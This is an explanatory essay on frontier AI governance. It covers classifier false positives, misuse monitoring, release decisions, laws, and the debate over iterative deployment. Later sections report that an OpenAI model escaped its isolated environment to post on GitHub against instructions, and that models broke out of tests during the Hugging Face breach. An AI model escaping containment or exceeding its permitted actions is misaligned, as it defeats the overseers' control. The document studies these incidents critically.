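In the earlier illustration, cutting the 9,999 false flags by 85 per cent leaves about 1,500. If the classifier still catches 95 harmful requests, about one flag in 17 is correct, up from one in 106. Most flags are still mistakes, but more than 8,000 people avoid a needless interruption.

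Unlike the illustration's percentage, Anthropic's 85 per cent counts all biology fallbacks, including correct ones. The company said it had checked that the classifier still generally caught harmful and dual-use research, but it did not publish catch rates from before and after the change. Outsiders can therefore see how much less the classifier interrupts people, but not whether it misses dangerous requests more often. Professional biologists probably now receive a larger share of the remaining fallbacks, because the update mostly helped other people.

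Complaints were probably only part of the reason for the August update. Anthropic had already promised in its launch announcement, before the public had used the model, to reduce false positives. In June it gave users several ways to report mistakes, including a feedback command in Claude Code and an appeal form, and it says these reports help it narrow the safeguards. But in its account of the update, Anthropic credits experts and does not say how it used reports from users. Complaints may have made the work more urgent or shown which harmless uses mattered most. The evidence that complaints changed Anthropic's plans is much stronger for the hidden limits, which it had defended in writing and dropped a day later.

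### The position with Fable 5.2

Anthropic has kept the same basic arrangement in two successors, Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2. On its help page, the company says the current Fable models can assist with routine cybersecurity tasks, but that users "should expect high fallback rates". It still advises against using them for professional biology research or drug development. The restriction on frontier AI development also remains, although Anthropic describes it as narrow.

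Users can now turn off automatic switching, in which case a flag pauses the conversation and lets them edit the message and retry. Flagged requests about biology or AI development now go to Opus 5, a newer model than Opus 4.8, so a mistaken flag may reduce the quality of the answer less than it did in June. Flagged requests about offensive cybersecurity still go to Opus 4.8. Some requests, such as attempts to extract the model's reasoning, get no fallback.

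Anthropic's billing rules give a rough idea of which classifiers are least likely to block harmless requests. If a classifier blocks a request before Fable has written anything, Anthropic charges for it when the reason is biology, distillation or AI development, but not when it is cybersecurity. The company says that charging disrupts coordinated attacks on its safeguards, and that it chose the three categories because they had the lowest false-positive rates as of September 2026. The cybersecurity classifier therefore seems to have a higher false-positive rate than the biology one. The government had pushed for stricter cybersecurity rules in June, while Anthropic had loosened its rules on biology. Someone whose biology question is wrongly flagged may have to pay for both the blocked request and the answer from Opus.

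The cybersecurity safeguards become harder to relax as the models become more capable. Anthropic says Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 had the strongest overall cyber capabilities of any models it had released by then. Even if the classifier's error rate stays the same, a dangerous request that it lets through could do more damage with each new model.

Anthropic can also look for misuse without interrupting users. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method the company has used since June. After Claude answers, the system adds a short instruction to assess the safety of the conversation. Claude reports whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, whether it refused, and how urgently a person should review the conversation. This takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the text.

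On Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78 per cent of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful and 94 per cent of those it considered high priority, with a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. The stronger classifier can make mistakes too, so the first two figures are not shares of all truly harmful conversations. The false-positive rate is the same as in the illustration, but here a false flag adds to a reviewer's workload without the user noticing. Zhang and colleagues say that the method has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods missed and helped Anthropic improve its other classifiers. The method works best against people who need many conversations to do harm, since Anthropic can stop them partway through, but it comes too late when a single answer would be dangerous.

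## Who can stop, delay or withdraw a product?

The developer normally decides whether to release, hold back or withdraw a product. At OpenAI and Anthropic, the chief executive makes or shares the final decision when a model may be dangerous. Governments seldom intervene as directly as in June 2026, when Claude Fable 5 went offline for 19 days because of a US government order. Most outsiders can only inspect a model, publish what they find or impose penalties afterwards.

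### Who decides inside the company

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations but cannot veto a launch. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, the chief executive or their delegate makes every final decision and can do so without the group's participation, so the group cannot, in OpenAI's word, "filibuster". OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and chooses its chair, who makes any final decisions needed within the group.

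Only the board of directors can overrule the chief executive. Its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports. But the framework does not require the board or the committee to approve a release in advance, so overruling a decision might mean withdrawing a product that people already use. Employees are a weaker check. They can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, and report suspected violations, which makes it harder for leadership to ignore a warning quietly.

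At Anthropic, the chief executive makes the final decision jointly with the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). They judge whether the company has assessed a model's risks adequately and whether training or release should go ahead. The policy does not specify what happens if they disagree. Even so, an officer who refuses to approve a release is in a stronger position than OpenAI's advisers, because OpenAI's chief executive does not need their agreement.

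The two then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold Anthropic to its public mission, and send both the latest Risk Report. The report gives the company's view on whether its models' benefits justify their dangers, and at least 200 employees see the full text. Anthropic publishes these reports every three to six months, so many releases fall between them, but it promises a separate analysis for a significantly more capable model.

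Since April 2026, the Trust has been able to demand an outside review of a Risk Report, and the reviewers need its approval. Otherwise a review is compulsory only if a model could automate AI research and the public version of the report leaves out important information. Reviewers get 30 days to comment publicly, but Anthropic does not have to wait for them before going ahead.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 leaves the decision to internal councils. If a model reaches a capability threshold, the relevant council must find the case for its safety adequate before general release. The framework does not specify who can overrule a council, so outsiders know less about who makes the final decision at Google DeepMind than at the other two companies.

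### When a rival is less careful

OpenAI's framework allows it to relax its safeguards if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without similar safeguards, as long as OpenAI remains more protective than the rival. Anthropic changed its policy more fundamentally in February 2026. Earlier versions committed it to reducing its models' risks to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. The current policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and does not promise that Anthropic will follow the industry-wide recommendations if others don't.

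Anthropic's reason is that the total danger depends on every developer. If one company paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would determine the pace of development, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on the strongest models. Anthropic says this has not happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rival's unprotected model creates a 5 per cent chance of a catastrophe each year. An attacker who can already use that model gains little from a second one, so releasing another might raise the chance to only 5.2 per cent. The second developer could reasonably argue that its model's benefits outweigh this marginal risk of 0.2 percentage points.

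But several developers can make this argument at once. If five companies sell similar unprotected models, each can truthfully say that stopping alone would hardly change anything, although the danger would mostly disappear if all five stopped. A company also has a commercial interest in concluding that its rivals are careless, and it may know little about their safeguards. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

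Anthropic, like OpenAI, has added conditions to limit abuse. If a comparison with rivals plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Trust must approve the Risk Report, which must also describe what the company has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, points out that this lets Anthropic signal that it considers the industry's risk unacceptably high even if it decides to proceed. Such a report would give governments useful evidence, but Anthropic would still release the model.

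Anthropic also promises to delay development and release in two situations, both involving models that could automate AI research. One is when Anthropic is clearly ahead and cannot yet make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. The other is when every competitor with such a model can make that argument and Anthropic has not matched their protections. The promises do not cover a close race in which at least one competitor cannot make that argument, when commercial pressure would probably be strongest. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" a pause in other cases.

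### Assessors inside the companies

In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees access similar to that of its own staff. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) likens them to the examiners who work full-time inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

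OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in mid-November. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays in publication. A delay could mean that a warning appears too late to influence a launch.

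Neither company announced that its assessors could block a release. In this respect they differ from bank examiners, who work for a regulator that can impose penalties, whereas METR has access to Anthropic because Anthropic invited it. Still, six people who work inside a company for months can learn far more than Apollo Research could in three days with GPT-6 Astra. They can also warn managers early, when changes are easier to make.

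### What the law requires

Three US states have passed laws on frontier AI. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). In the European Union, the AI Act sets duties for developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice explains how they can comply.

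| Law | Duties before or at release | Duties afterwards | Main power over the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model | Report critical safety incidents within 15 days | Fines |
| New York RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework | Report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | Fines of up to $1 million for a first violation |
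| Illinois SB 315 | Similar to the other two states | Independent audits every year from 2028 | Audits and penalties |
| EU AI Act | Assess and reduce severe risks, and document the results | Keep the assessment current and report serious incidents | Fines, and demands to restrict or withdraw a model |

None of the state laws makes a developer wait for the state's permission to release a model. They mainly require a developer to write down its safety rules, and it can be penalized for breaking them. Illinois goes further by requiring audits, in which someone outside the company checks whether it follows its rules. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes the audits in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) as the first such requirement in a state law.

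The EU's powers are stronger. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the European Commission can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and it can fine a developer that refuses. The Commission has been able to use these powers since August 2026. Of these laws, the AI Act comes closest to letting a regulator forbid a product, but it works mostly after release, and a developer does not need a licence from the Commission to launch.

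OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* shows how a company fits these duties into its procedures. OpenAI says it will not release a model whose remaining risks exceed an acceptable level, and it records why it considers the risks acceptable and what could make that judgment wrong. It also considers every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. For the EU, the board of its Irish subsidiary oversees the process. But OpenAI decides first which risks are acceptable, and a regulator that disagrees has to challenge that decision.

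Governments can also make requests without relying on an AI law. In the summer of 2026, the US government asked OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners. OpenAI agreed, disclosed the request in the system card, and made the models widely available on 9 July. Refusing a request carries no legal penalty in itself, but the government used export controls against Anthropic's Fable 5 the same summer, so developers had reason to take requests seriously. Requests are also harder for the public to judge than orders, because a government does not have to publish them or explain what would satisfy it.

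The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, oversees AI companies through its existing power over unfair or deceptive business practices. In mid-October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). Anthropic said the inquiry could lead to significant costs and change how it designs its models.

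An FTC case can end with limits on a product. In 2023, the pharmacy chain Rite Aid settled a case by agreeing not to use facial recognition for surveillance for five years. The FTC can also act against deception, which may give published safety promises more force, since a company that advertises a safeguard it does not use may be misleading its customers. But such cases usually take years, and the FTC does not review AI models before release.

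Some members of Congress want more direct power and were stepping up efforts to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill in August, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), an article on Rep. Lieu's website. The push followed disclosures that AI systems from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had been involved in security incidents.

### Grok's image editing

Public pressure and older laws forced changes to Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, well before any new AI law applied. In late December 2025, Musk's social network X made it easy to edit other people's photographs with Grok. Users could ask Grok to change a picture that a stranger had posted, and Grok would publish the result in a reply. Many asked it to undress women or put them in bikinis, and some used pictures of children.

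The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. At that rate, each day the company took to respond meant over 270,000 more images.

X's first major restriction, on 9 January 2026, allowed only paying subscribers to request images from Grok on the network. This meant fewer people could make the images, and those who did were easier to identify, but subscribers could still use Grok to undress people in pictures. The British government objected that X had turned the creation of unlawful images into a premium service. On 14 January, X said it would block all users, including subscribers, from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing. Reuters reporters later found that Grok still produced some sexualised images, even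 after they told it that the people shown had not consented.

Authorities acted while the company was making these changes. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened an investigation into X on 12 January, and California's attorney general opened one into xAI two days later. The European Commission followed on 26 January, using its law on large online platforms. None of them needed a law on frontier AI. Such a law might not have helped much, because California's defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion of damage, and Grok harmed a very large number of people separately.

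The EU then banned this kind of product through an amendment to the AI Act, which came into force in July 2026. The amendment prohibits AI "nudification" apps and AI-generated child sexual abuse material, and the prohibition has applied since 2 December, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The ban began to apply about 11 months after the images spread on X, which was fast for legislation but far too slow for the people in the pictures, who depended on the company to restrict its own feature.

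### Amodei's proposals

OpenAI and Anthropic, which published policy proposals eight days apart in June 2026, disagree about whether an outside body should be able to stop a release. Under OpenAI's proposal, an independent evaluator could not block a release, while Anthropic's would let the government block or reverse one after a failed test, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). Anthropic modelled its proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wanted compulsory tests for cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research.

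In November, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposing a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and controls on the pace of frontier development. The law would let the government block risky training as well as releases. Amodei opposes a general pause, arguing that it is infeasible and could let authoritarian states build powerful AI first.

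Under the speed limit, a developer that trains a much stronger model would have to wait before using it to help build the next one. Amodei suggests that the law set this wait at 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic is voluntarily trying 14 days, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*.

A wait of fixed length slows development proportionally more when models take less time to build. To illustrate with invented building times, suppose that each new model takes 120 days. A 14-day wait would lengthen that by about 12 per cent, and a 90-day wait by 75 per cent. If AI research assistants cut the building time to 10 days, a 90-day wait would stretch each generation to 100 days, allowing fewer than four a year, while a 14-day wait would allow 15. Anthropic's voluntary version would therefore do little to limit very rapid self-improvement. Developers could also keep using the previous model for research during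 the wait, so the real slowdown would be smaller in every case.

The wait restricts research and would not by itself keep a new model from customers. Anthropic has also delayed future products more directly. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and improve alignment work. No security incident prompted the delay. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, describes a separate pause in the general release of new advanced models, which affects customers months sooner than a training delay would.

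Critics argue that a law like this would entrench large companies. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). The usual economic argument is that fixed costs take up a larger share of a smaller company's revenue. If audits, evaluators and reports cost $20 million a year (an invented figure), a company with $500 million of revenue would spend 4 per cent of it on compliance, and one with $50 billion would spend 0.04 per cent. A slower pace would also give the leading company more time to earn money from its existing models before a competitor overtook it.

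*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) responds to Amodei's first essay on the subject in September. Karpf agrees that commercial competition is dangerous and that regulation can change it, but he objects to letting the industry police itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow down. Even a sincere chief executive may find it easier to favour rules that suit the company's current position.

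Anthropic's June proposal partly addresses the cost argument. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, it would apply only to developers that train models with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations and are also very large, for example because they earn over $500 million from AI. Most start-ups would be exempt, though a growing company would face the costs just as it became a serious competitor. The waiting period might even help smaller rivals by slowing the leader and giving the others time to catch up. The power to block training is harder to assess, because a government could use it against a reckless leader or against a challenger about to overtake the leader.

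Other parts of the plan would be strange choices for a company that only wanted protection. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei as saying that states should be free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and that obeying the federal law should not shield a company from lawsuits. Mowshowitz agrees with both points but considers Anthropic's idea of good safety practice "woefully inadequate". The two provisions would expose Anthropic to more regulation and more claims for damages, but they would do the same to its competitors, and a large company can better afford to defend itself in court.

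## Does releasing products step by step make AI safer?

Proposals to delay or block a model assume that people will be safer without it for a while. OpenAI argues that withholding models also has a safety cost, because developers and the public learn to handle AI by using it. It calls its approach iterative deployment, which means releasing AI systems in stages and using what it learns from each stage to improve the next. The case for it rests on five claims:

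1. Real use reveals problems that tests miss.
2. What developers learn from one model helps them make stronger models safe.
3. Early problems do little harm, and developers can undo it.
4. Society adapts as models improve.
5. Developers act on what they learn.

Releasing products step by step may reduce some dangers, such as a chatbot that flatters people, but not others, such as a model that can design a virus.

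### From GPT-2 to a general principle

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write several coherent paragraphs, but published only a small version. It worried that people would use the full model to produce deceptive, biased or abusive text on a large scale. MIT Technology Review reported that some researchers considered this a smart precaution and others a publicity stunt. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019), an essay from the same month, set out a case for publishing the whole model but left open whether OpenAI should have done so.

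In May 2019, OpenAI switched to "staged release" for GPT-2, publishing larger and larger versions. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) explains that the gaps between versions gave OpenAI time to study risks and benefits. The first version had 124 million weights. OpenAI followed it with a 355-million-weight version in May, a 774-million-weight version in August and the full model, with 1.5 billion weights, in November.

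Outside researchers studied GPT-2 in the meantime. Cornell University researchers asked people to rate the credibility of its text, and the average score out of 10 was 6.07 for the May version, 6.72 for the August version and 6.91 for the full model. The small final increase made OpenAI more willing to release the full model, according to OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release*. Another team showed that extremists could retrain GPT-2 to write propaganda, but OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of actual misuse. Withholding the model was also becoming less effective because others were replicating it. By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had done so, according to its *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*.

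In June 2020, OpenAI offered GPT-3 through an API instead of publishing its weights. Access began as a private trial, and OpenAI reviewed each customer's application before it could go live. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for not publishing the weights: selling access would pay for research, few organisations could afford to run such a large model themselves, and OpenAI could cut off anyone who misused it.

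OpenAI later turned this practice into a general principle. Its *Planning for AGI and beyond* argues that releasing weaker systems first reduces the number of situations in which humanity has only "one shot to get it right". OpenAI uses AGI, or artificial general intelligence, to mean AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. *How we think about safety and alignment*, which OpenAI published in 2025, adds that AGI will probably arrive through a series of increasingly useful systems, so the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one. It attributes the caution over GPT-2 to an older belief that AGI would arrive in a sudden leap.

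Miles Brundage, who worked on the GPT-2 release and later led OpenAI's policy research, called this a rewriting of history. According to Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, he said that none of the caution had depended on expecting a leap, and that OpenAI had released GPT-2 in steps and shared lessons at each one. OpenAI's documents from 2019 support his account of the motive, since they discuss misuse. But the company didn't adopt staged release until May, after it had withheld the larger versions for three months.

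Brundage's larger worry was that OpenAI was setting up a burden of proof under which it would "just keep shipping" unless someone had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) called the concern about GPT-2 "a misplaced worry" but credited it with leading OpenAI to iterative deployment. He also wrote that iterative deployment was not OpenAI's only safety strategy, and that developers might sometimes have to work with governments to solve serious safety problems before going further.

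GPT-2's harmless record does not show that the caution was a mistake. If the chance of serious misuse had been one in 20 (an invented figure), the precaution would have looked unnecessary afterwards 19 times out of 20.

### Does use reveal what tests miss?

There is good evidence that releasing products step by step makes AI safer. According to OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), the company had expected people to misuse GPT-3 mainly for political disinformation. It stopped hundreds of people and groups with a much wider range of aims, including advertising dubious medical products and acting out racist fantasies. OpenAI had also limited the length of GPT-3's answers because it worried about long misleading articles. A pilot study then found that the limits had little effect on rule-breaking, and OpenAI came to suspect that short posts were the greater risk.

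OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a more recent case, involving a model that the company built to work alone for very long periods. When some employees began using it in 2026, it did things that OpenAI's existing tests had not caught. In one task, the model had instructions to post its results only to Slack, but it spent an hour finding a way out of its isolated environment and posted them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures, added a monitor that reviews whole sessions, and then restored limited access.

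OpenAI concluded that the experience supported iterative deployment. But no customer had access to the model, and the GitHub incident happened during an internal evaluation, so the case is better evidence for realistic, closely watched trials than for public release. Some problems do require wider public use to find, because a company's employees are unlikely to advertise fake medicines or confide a delusion to a chatbot.

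Developers can find some of the other problems before release by replaying past conversations with a new model. As such methods improve, they have less reason to let the public discover ordinary faults. But the method still depends on earlier releases, which supply the conversations.

### Do the lessons carry over to stronger models?

Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when a developer releases models often and changes little each time. He was not convinced that OpenAI's models would change so little between releases. OpenAI concedes that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones.

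Gradual improvements in accuracy can produce a sudden jump in what a model can do. Suppose a cyberattack has 50 steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time completes the attack about once in 200 tries. At 95 per cent it succeeds about once in 13 tries, and at 99 per cent about three times in five. A developer that watched people use the 90 per cent model would have seen almost no successful attacks and might have concluded that the danger was distant.

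OpenAI's long-running model was a real example of such a jump. Earlier models had stopped trying when they could not reach GitHub, which made the isolated environment look more secure than it was.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, makes this his main objection in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*. He argues that several abrupt changes have already happened, including GPT-4 and the reasoning model o1, and that the most important ones are still to come. He expects some safety methods to stop working just as models become capable enough to make a failure disastrous.

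He also doubts that adding more safeguards would solve this. If four safeguards each fail 10 per cent of the time and fail independently, all four fail together once in 10,000 attempts. If the same skill defeats all four, they fail together once in ten attempts. Evidence from misuse by ordinary people may therefore make a set of safeguards look much stronger than it would be against a very capable model.

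Some lessons have carried over. Astra never attacked the surrounding systems in the test that OpenAI based on the Hugging Face incident. This is encouraging, but the test covers a danger OpenAI had already seen, so it provides little evidence about dangers that will first appear in a stronger model.

### Are early harms small and reversible?

Mowshowitz thinks a developer can responsibly release a model much more aggressively if it keeps control of the weights, because nobody can recall weights once they are published. GPT-2's staged release offered only partial protection of this kind. OpenAI could have held back the next, larger version, but it could not recall the versions people had already downloaded.

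Information can also be impossible to take back once it is released. OpenAI quickly closed the GitHub post made by its long-running model, but other people had already seen it. The post described a faster way to train a small language model, and six later record-setting entries in a public competition cited it. The post did no obvious damage, but a leaked password or instructions for making a weapon would have been just as hard to take back.

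Like A/B testing, releasing a model to a small group first gives little warning of very rare misuse, such as an attempt at mass murder, and even one successful attempt could be unacceptable. Developers therefore rely on capability tests for these dangers.

Models can also cause harm before release, so a developer that never released anything would still face this risk. The Hugging Face breach happened during internal testing, and a model that Meta was still developing hacked an outside system after a testing company made a configuration mistake, according to a news report on the website of Rep. Lieu's office. These incidents seem to have done limited damage. The OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) records that no customer data was stolen. So far the incidents fit OpenAI's claim that early harms are small, but the next one could do more harm.

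### Does society have time to adapt?

Altman argues that society and technology "co-evolve, and that requires time". OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 offers some support. During that release, Hugging Face and a team from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington adopted similar plans for their own models. Researchers also used the time to work on detecting machine-written text. OpenAI's detector caught about 95 per cent of the full model's output, which the company considered too low to rely on alone.

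OpenAI has since sped up its releases. It released GPT-2 in stages over nine months, but between July and November 2026 it released GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.2. Frequent releases can make each step smaller, as Trager recommends, but they do not give schools, courts or software maintainers any more time to adapt to the total change in AI over a year.

Releases may also shorten that time. Mowshowitz points out that ChatGPT acted as a "starting gun" for a huge increase in spending on AI. But without releases, people would have had little reason to prepare for a technology they had never seen.

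OpenAI accepts that gradual adaptation has limits. Its *AI progress and recommendations* considers a future in which superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) spreads faster than any earlier technology. The company writes that if society could not adapt in the "normal way", ordinary regulation would probably not do much either, and developers would need to work closely with several governments.

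### Do developers act on what they learn?

OpenAI has sometimes stopped work even when this caused significant disruption. It paused the long-running model, and in August it disclosed a two-week pause in some of its training. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon wrote that it was a good sign for safety that the company took down a system its staff loved, even though this slowed their work. Dean Ball, who by then worked for OpenAI, argued for careful measurement and transparency rather than alarm or complacency. Mowshowitz quotes both in *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*.

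Mowshowitz praised the pause and the candid report, but he objected that OpenAI had mostly become better at catching the model's attempts to break rules. He thinks iterative deployment works if developers use it to find and fix the underlying problem, but that patching each new symptom is like "sitting on a time bomb". OpenAI said it had also trained the model to remember instructions better during long sessions, but Mowshowitz doubts that forgetting was the main cause of the attempts. OpenAI reported that its new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions. It did not publish how often the model attempted them before and after the changes, which would help settle the disagreement.

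OpenAI was also slow to apply the lesson elsewhere. It published its account of the long-running model on 20 July 2026 and disclosed its role in the Hugging Face breach the next day. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and escaping their test environments. It had built a monitor for one model's long sessions but did not yet monitor every test in which a model could use tools.

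Commercial pressure makes it harder for developers to fix a problem that users like. Even after OpenAI rolled back the flattering GPT-4o update, much of the flattery remained. In December 2025, Simo wrote in *Joining OpenAI at 10* that the company optimises its products for helping people achieve their goals rather than for "time spent or other engagement metrics". Yet two months earlier, Nick Turley's internal goals had included increasing daily users.

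Safety and profit do not always conflict. OpenAI developed InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions better, for its long-term alignment research, and customers overwhelmingly preferred it. But OpenAI acknowledged in 2022 that what is useful to a customer can be bad for society, giving automated copywriting as an example. Mowshowitz thinks iterative deployment is "primarily a business case". He agreed in 2025 that the safety argument also supported it, but considered this essentially a coincidence. If so, the most important cases are those in which a company would lose a popular product by stopping. The pauses of 2026, however, mostly affected research and unreleased models.

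### What withholding costs

The best reply to the critics is that a withheld model cannot help anyone either. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, calling for "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere" even after an AI system had attacked his company. OpenAI adds that wide access spreads power among more people and brings in new ideas.

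Whether a delay is worthwhile depends mostly on how likely a disaster is. Suppose a model would save ten lives a week by giving better medical advice. Delaying it for eight weeks would lead to 80 more deaths. If releasing it without the delay could cause a disaster that kills a million people, the delay is worthwhile when it lowers the chance of that disaster by more than 0.008 percentage points, or one in 12,500. People who agree about the benefits can still disagree about the delay, because nobody can measure such a small probability well.

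Developers can sometimes release a model to a limited group first. Project Glasswing gave selected defenders Mythos Preview months before the public got a model of the same class. It could not meet Delangue's demand, because small volunteer projects are defenders too, and it would be hard to keep attackers out of a programme open to every defender.

### Staged release and repair after launch

Companies can use "iterative deployment" to mean two different practices. One is a staged release with stopping rules, in which a developer starts with a small group, decides in advance what would prevent it from going further, and checks before each expansion. The other is launching to everyone and repairing whatever goes wrong. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, was referring to the second when he told Nolan that OpenAI's approach amounted to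 "reckless experimenting on the public".

Releasing a product in stages can greatly reduce the number of people harmed by a fault before staff notice it. Suppose a fault seriously harms one user in 10,000 each week, and staff need to see 20 cases to recognise the pattern. In a first stage with 200,000 users, they would have 20 cases after a week. If all 1.2 billion ChatGPT users got the new version at once, about 17,000 people would be harmed on the first day.

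OpenAI's releases have varied in how closely they follow the staged approach:

| Release | Who got it first | What could stop the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | Anyone, but only the smallest version | Misuse or researchers' findings, with no fixed limit |
| GPT-3, 2020 | Approved testers and customers | OpenAI's review of each application |
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Users in a small A/B test, then everyone within two days | Poor test results, but OpenAI had no release test for flattery |
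| Long-running model, 2026 | Some employees, under monitoring | Failures during use, which led OpenAI to pause access |

None of these had a published limit on observed harm, such as a rate of serious incidents above which OpenAI would stop. Without one, a company under pressure can decide after each incident that the problem is tolerable. OpenAI's own *Planning for AGI and beyond* called for public standards on when a developer should stop a training run or withdraw a model. Mowshowitz similarly supports iterative deployment only if developers use it partly to work out when to stop.

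### What evidence would settle the disagreement?

A record without catastrophes is weak evidence for either side. If each major release carried a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe, 20 releases would still have an 82 per cent chance of passing without one. If the risk were 0.1 per cent, that chance would be 98 per cent. A tenfold difference in risk therefore makes a clean record of 20 releases only about 1.2 times as likely.

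Developers could learn more from each release by publishing beforehand what they expect to go wrong, then comparing those predictions with what happens. OpenAI did this for 20 kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4. The comparison covered ordinary ChatGPT conversations, so it could not test forecasts about cyberattacks or effects on society. A fuller record would also list the problems that nobody predicted, how many people each one affected before the developer noticed, how long it took to fix, and whether it returned in a later model.

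If OpenAI is right, developers should find more of the unexpected problems while few people have the model, old faults should rarely come back, and forecasts should stay about as accurate when capability jumps. If the critics are right, the largest forecast errors should come at those jumps, and developers should keep repairing variations of the same fault. Comparing staged releases with immediate ones would also help, but developers probably take more care with the models that worry them most, so a simple comparison could make staging look worse than it is.

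Someone outside the company also needs to check the figures. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (April 2026) argued that government testers could not verify whether a model was safe to release, which left the public relying on OpenAI's word. The assessors to whom OpenAI gave access in November could begin to provide this check if their agreed scope lets them compare the company's forecasts with its incident records.
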